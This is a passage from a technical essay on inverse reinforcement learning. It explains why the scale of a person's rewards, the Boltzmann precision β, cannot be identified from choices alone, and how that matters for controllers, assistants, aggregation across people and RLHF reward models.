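A second source of behavior can remove much of the ambiguity about rewards. Cao and colleagues consider two maximum-entropy agents who have the same reward function but different discount factors, or who act in environments that respond differently to their actions. If the two problems differ enough, the observer can recover the rewards up to a single added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a rank condition that an observer can use to check whether the problems differ enough, and extend it to any number of agents. They also show that if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past, no number of agents is enough.

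None of this fixes the scale. Cao and colleagues show that every reward function consistent with a policy has the form

R(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the value of being in state s. They take α as known. If it isn't, doubling α and v doubles R, and the observer can do this for every agent and every environment at once. With two sufficiently different agents who have the same α, the observer is left with two free numbers, the constant and the scale.

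Virk and colleagues contrast the scale problem in games with the additive ambiguity that earlier papers on single agents studied. The contrast describes those papers accurately, but both problems arise with single agents. The scale problem doesn't appear in the earlier papers because they assume α is known.

Suppose a second owner has the same kind of machine and the same β but cares only about the current week (γ = 0). This owner runs a good machine 95 percent of the time and a worn one 62 percent of the time (log-odds of 3 and 0.5). Earnings of $600 and $100 with β = 0.5 fit both owners' choices, as do earnings of $300 and $50 with β = 1.

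Two agents can reveal the ratio of their precisions, much as two opponents did in the zero-sum games of the second section. The condition of the machine next week depends only on this week's action, so future consequences cancel when we compare a good machine with a worn one. For either owner,

log-odds of running a good machine − log-odds of running a worn one = β × (6 − 1).

The difference is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5 for the first owner and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the second, so they are equally precise if they value the earnings equally. If the second difference had been 1.25, the second owner would be half as precise or would care half as much about money.

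Getting the size of β requires a reward of known size, as with the money anchors of the fourth section. Suppose the observer knows that the first owner's discount factor is 0.5 and that a week of servicing is worth nothing to the owner. The Boltzmann rule then gives

value of running a good machine = 3/β, and value of running a worn machine = 0.5/β.

The ratio is six to one for any β. If the owner cares only about the money, one invoice showing that a week with a good machine brings in $600 gives β = 3/6 = 0.5 per $100.

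Economists often fix the reward of one action at zero in every state, which removes the freedom to shape rewards but leaves their scale open, as the formulas containing β show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a looser constraint, in which a separate data set supplies the average reward in each state, such as the average outcome for patients in a given condition. In a simulation with 20 actions, using 5,000 such records roughly halved the error in the estimated rewards compared with fixing one action's reward at zero.

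Outcomes measured in real units don't settle the scale by themselves, because for every noise scale τ (that is, 1/β) some reward function matches both the observed policy and the averages. The paper sets τ to 1 and notes that interpreting the size of the rewards requires a scale from outside. In the machine example, average earnings in each state would be enough only if we also knew that servicing is worth zero.

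### When the size of a reward changes a decision

This ambiguity doesn't matter for many uses. A navigation app that recommends the best route under the inferred rewards will recommend the same route if they all double. The same is true of a robot that has to copy a skilled worker on the same task.

Even then, a reward learned with one discount factor, or with one set of rules for how states change, need not give the right policy for another, as Skalse and Abate prove. For example, the shaped rewards above fit the first owner perfectly. But for someone who cares only about this week, servicing a worn machine is better under the shaped rewards (2 against 1), while running it is better under the true rewards (1 against 0), and knowing β would not correct this.

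Identification is harder when agents don't discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents whose plans change over time, such as someone who joins a gym intending to exercise and then prefers to go home. Observing such agents' behavior may not be enough to determine even which policy is best for them.

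The scale of the rewards does matter once the observer adds something measured in other units. Suppose an automatic controller takes over the machine, using rewards inferred from the owner's behavior and the formula 3/β. The electricity company then starts charging $400 for each week the machine runs.

| β assumed, per $100 | Inferred value of running a good machine | Value after the charge | What the controller does |
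|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1,200 | $800 | Runs it whenever it is good |
| 0.5 (correct) | $600 | $200 | Runs it whenever it is good |
| 1 | $300 | −$100 | Never runs it |

Before the charge, all three values of β lead to the same policy of running a good machine and servicing a worn one. Afterward, a controller that overestimates β by a factor of two shuts the machine down permanently and gives up $200 every second week. Underestimating β is harmless at this charge, but at a charge of $800, when the correct decision is to stop, a controller that assumes β is 0.25 keeps running the machine and loses $200 each time. In general, overestimating a person's precision makes the inferred interests too small relative to known costs, and underestimating it makes them too large.

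The same ambiguity affects whether an assistant should ask a person what they want. Suppose a household assistant is 70 percent sure which of two heating settings someone wants, and interrupting to ask costs that person the equivalent of 50 cents. The person's past choices between the settings have log-odds of 1.2. If β is 1 per dollar, the wrong setting costs $1.20, so the expected loss from guessing is 36 cents and the assistant should guess. If β is 0.5 per dollar, the wrong setting costs $2.40, so the expected loss is 72 cents and the assistant should ask.

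Adding rewards across people requires knowing each person's β. Suppose two people share a house. One chooses the warm setting over the cool one with log-odds of 2, and the other chooses the cool one with log-odds of 1. If both have the same β, the warm setting has the higher total reward. But if the first has a β of 2 per dollar and the second has a β of 0.5 per dollar, the first values the warm setting at $1 more than the cool one, while the second values the cool setting at $2 more, so the cool setting has the higher total. An observer who sets β to 1 for everyone would therefore give more weight to people who choose more consistently. Even with the right values of β, adding dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to both people.

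### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can also reveal a reward function by watching two clips of behavior and saying which is better. The usual model of these choices is the logit rule, with each clip's discounted total reward as its payoff and β as the precision.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if β is known, unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every possible transition. These comparisons eliminate the ambiguity from potential shaping because raters can compare single steps with each other and with an empty clip worth zero. If β is unknown, only the scale of the reward remains undetermined.

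Raters who made no errors would be less informative, because their comparisons would show only which clip is better. Error rates also show how much better it is, but only in units of the raters' own noise.

Chatbot developers train reward models on comparisons of this kind. They then commonly train the chatbot to maximize the learned reward r minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight w times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of an earlier version. The best policy multiplies the earlier version's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/w), so doubling the learned rewards has the same effect as halving w.

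Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time. With β fixed at 1, the learned rewards differ by 1. If the earlier version gave both answers equally often and w is 0.5, the trained chatbot gives A 88 percent of the time. Now suppose less careful raters with the same opinions prefer A only 62 percent of the time. The learned rewards then differ by 0.5, and the chatbot gives A 73 percent of the time. With the same penalty weight, the chatbot follows the second group's opinions less closely. A developer can choose w by trial and error without knowing β, but the chosen value may not suit a reward model trained on other raters.

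### Estimating β

Many methods don't estimate β. Cao and colleagues observe that the maximum-entropy methods developed from 2008 onward in effect set it to 1. Recent papers also tend to take it as given. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which carries a learned reward from one task to another, assumes the temperature is known, "following a common convention". It suggests that later work could learn the temperature together with the reward, or tune it on a validation criterion. For the reasons above, neither approach would identify the scale from choices alone. A validation criterion could help if it used information beyond the choices, such as performance on a task with a known cost.

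*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when the assumed β is wrong. It uses small grid maps and four values of β, which produce experts ranging from random to optimal, and pairs every assumed value with every true one. Slightly underestimating the expert's precision appeared to do less harm than overestimating it, though the effect also depended on the amount of data. This finding may not apply to decisions like the one about the machine, where the size of the charge determines which error is worse.

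Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a separate function β(s) for each person, so that a person can be skilled in some states and clumsy in others. The model multiplies the reward in each state by β(s), so one person's data can't separate the two. Someone who seems to care little in a given state may instead be clumsy there. To separate reward from skill, Lerner assumes that several people share a reward function, reasoning that an experimenter can tell them all to pursue the same goal.

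That assumption can identify how precise people are relative to each other, as with the two machine owners, but not the common scale. It also requires that people who heard the same instructions care equally about following them. The evidence so far is thin. In one toy example, the method recovered the parameters that had generated the data, choosing from a limited set of candidate values. Lerner planned to use recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but did not reach that stage.

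The same reasoning applies to different kinds of feedback. If one person both demonstrates a task and compares clips of it, a shared reward function lets the observer estimate whether the person is more precise when demonstrating or comparing, but not how precise the person is at either.

The most direct way to get an absolute β is to estimate it from tasks where the experimenter sets the rewards, then apply the estimate to tasks where the rewards are unknown. Noti did something similar for games, using a λ fitted to known payoffs. This approach relies on the invariance assumption, which the stake experiments contradict. In the easier game of Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, for example, an observer might measure β in the group playing for 50 cents and use it to interpret the choices of the group playing for $20. The observer would conclude that the $20 was worth about $1 to them. The calibration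 tasks therefore need stakes close to those of the decisions the observer wants to interpret.
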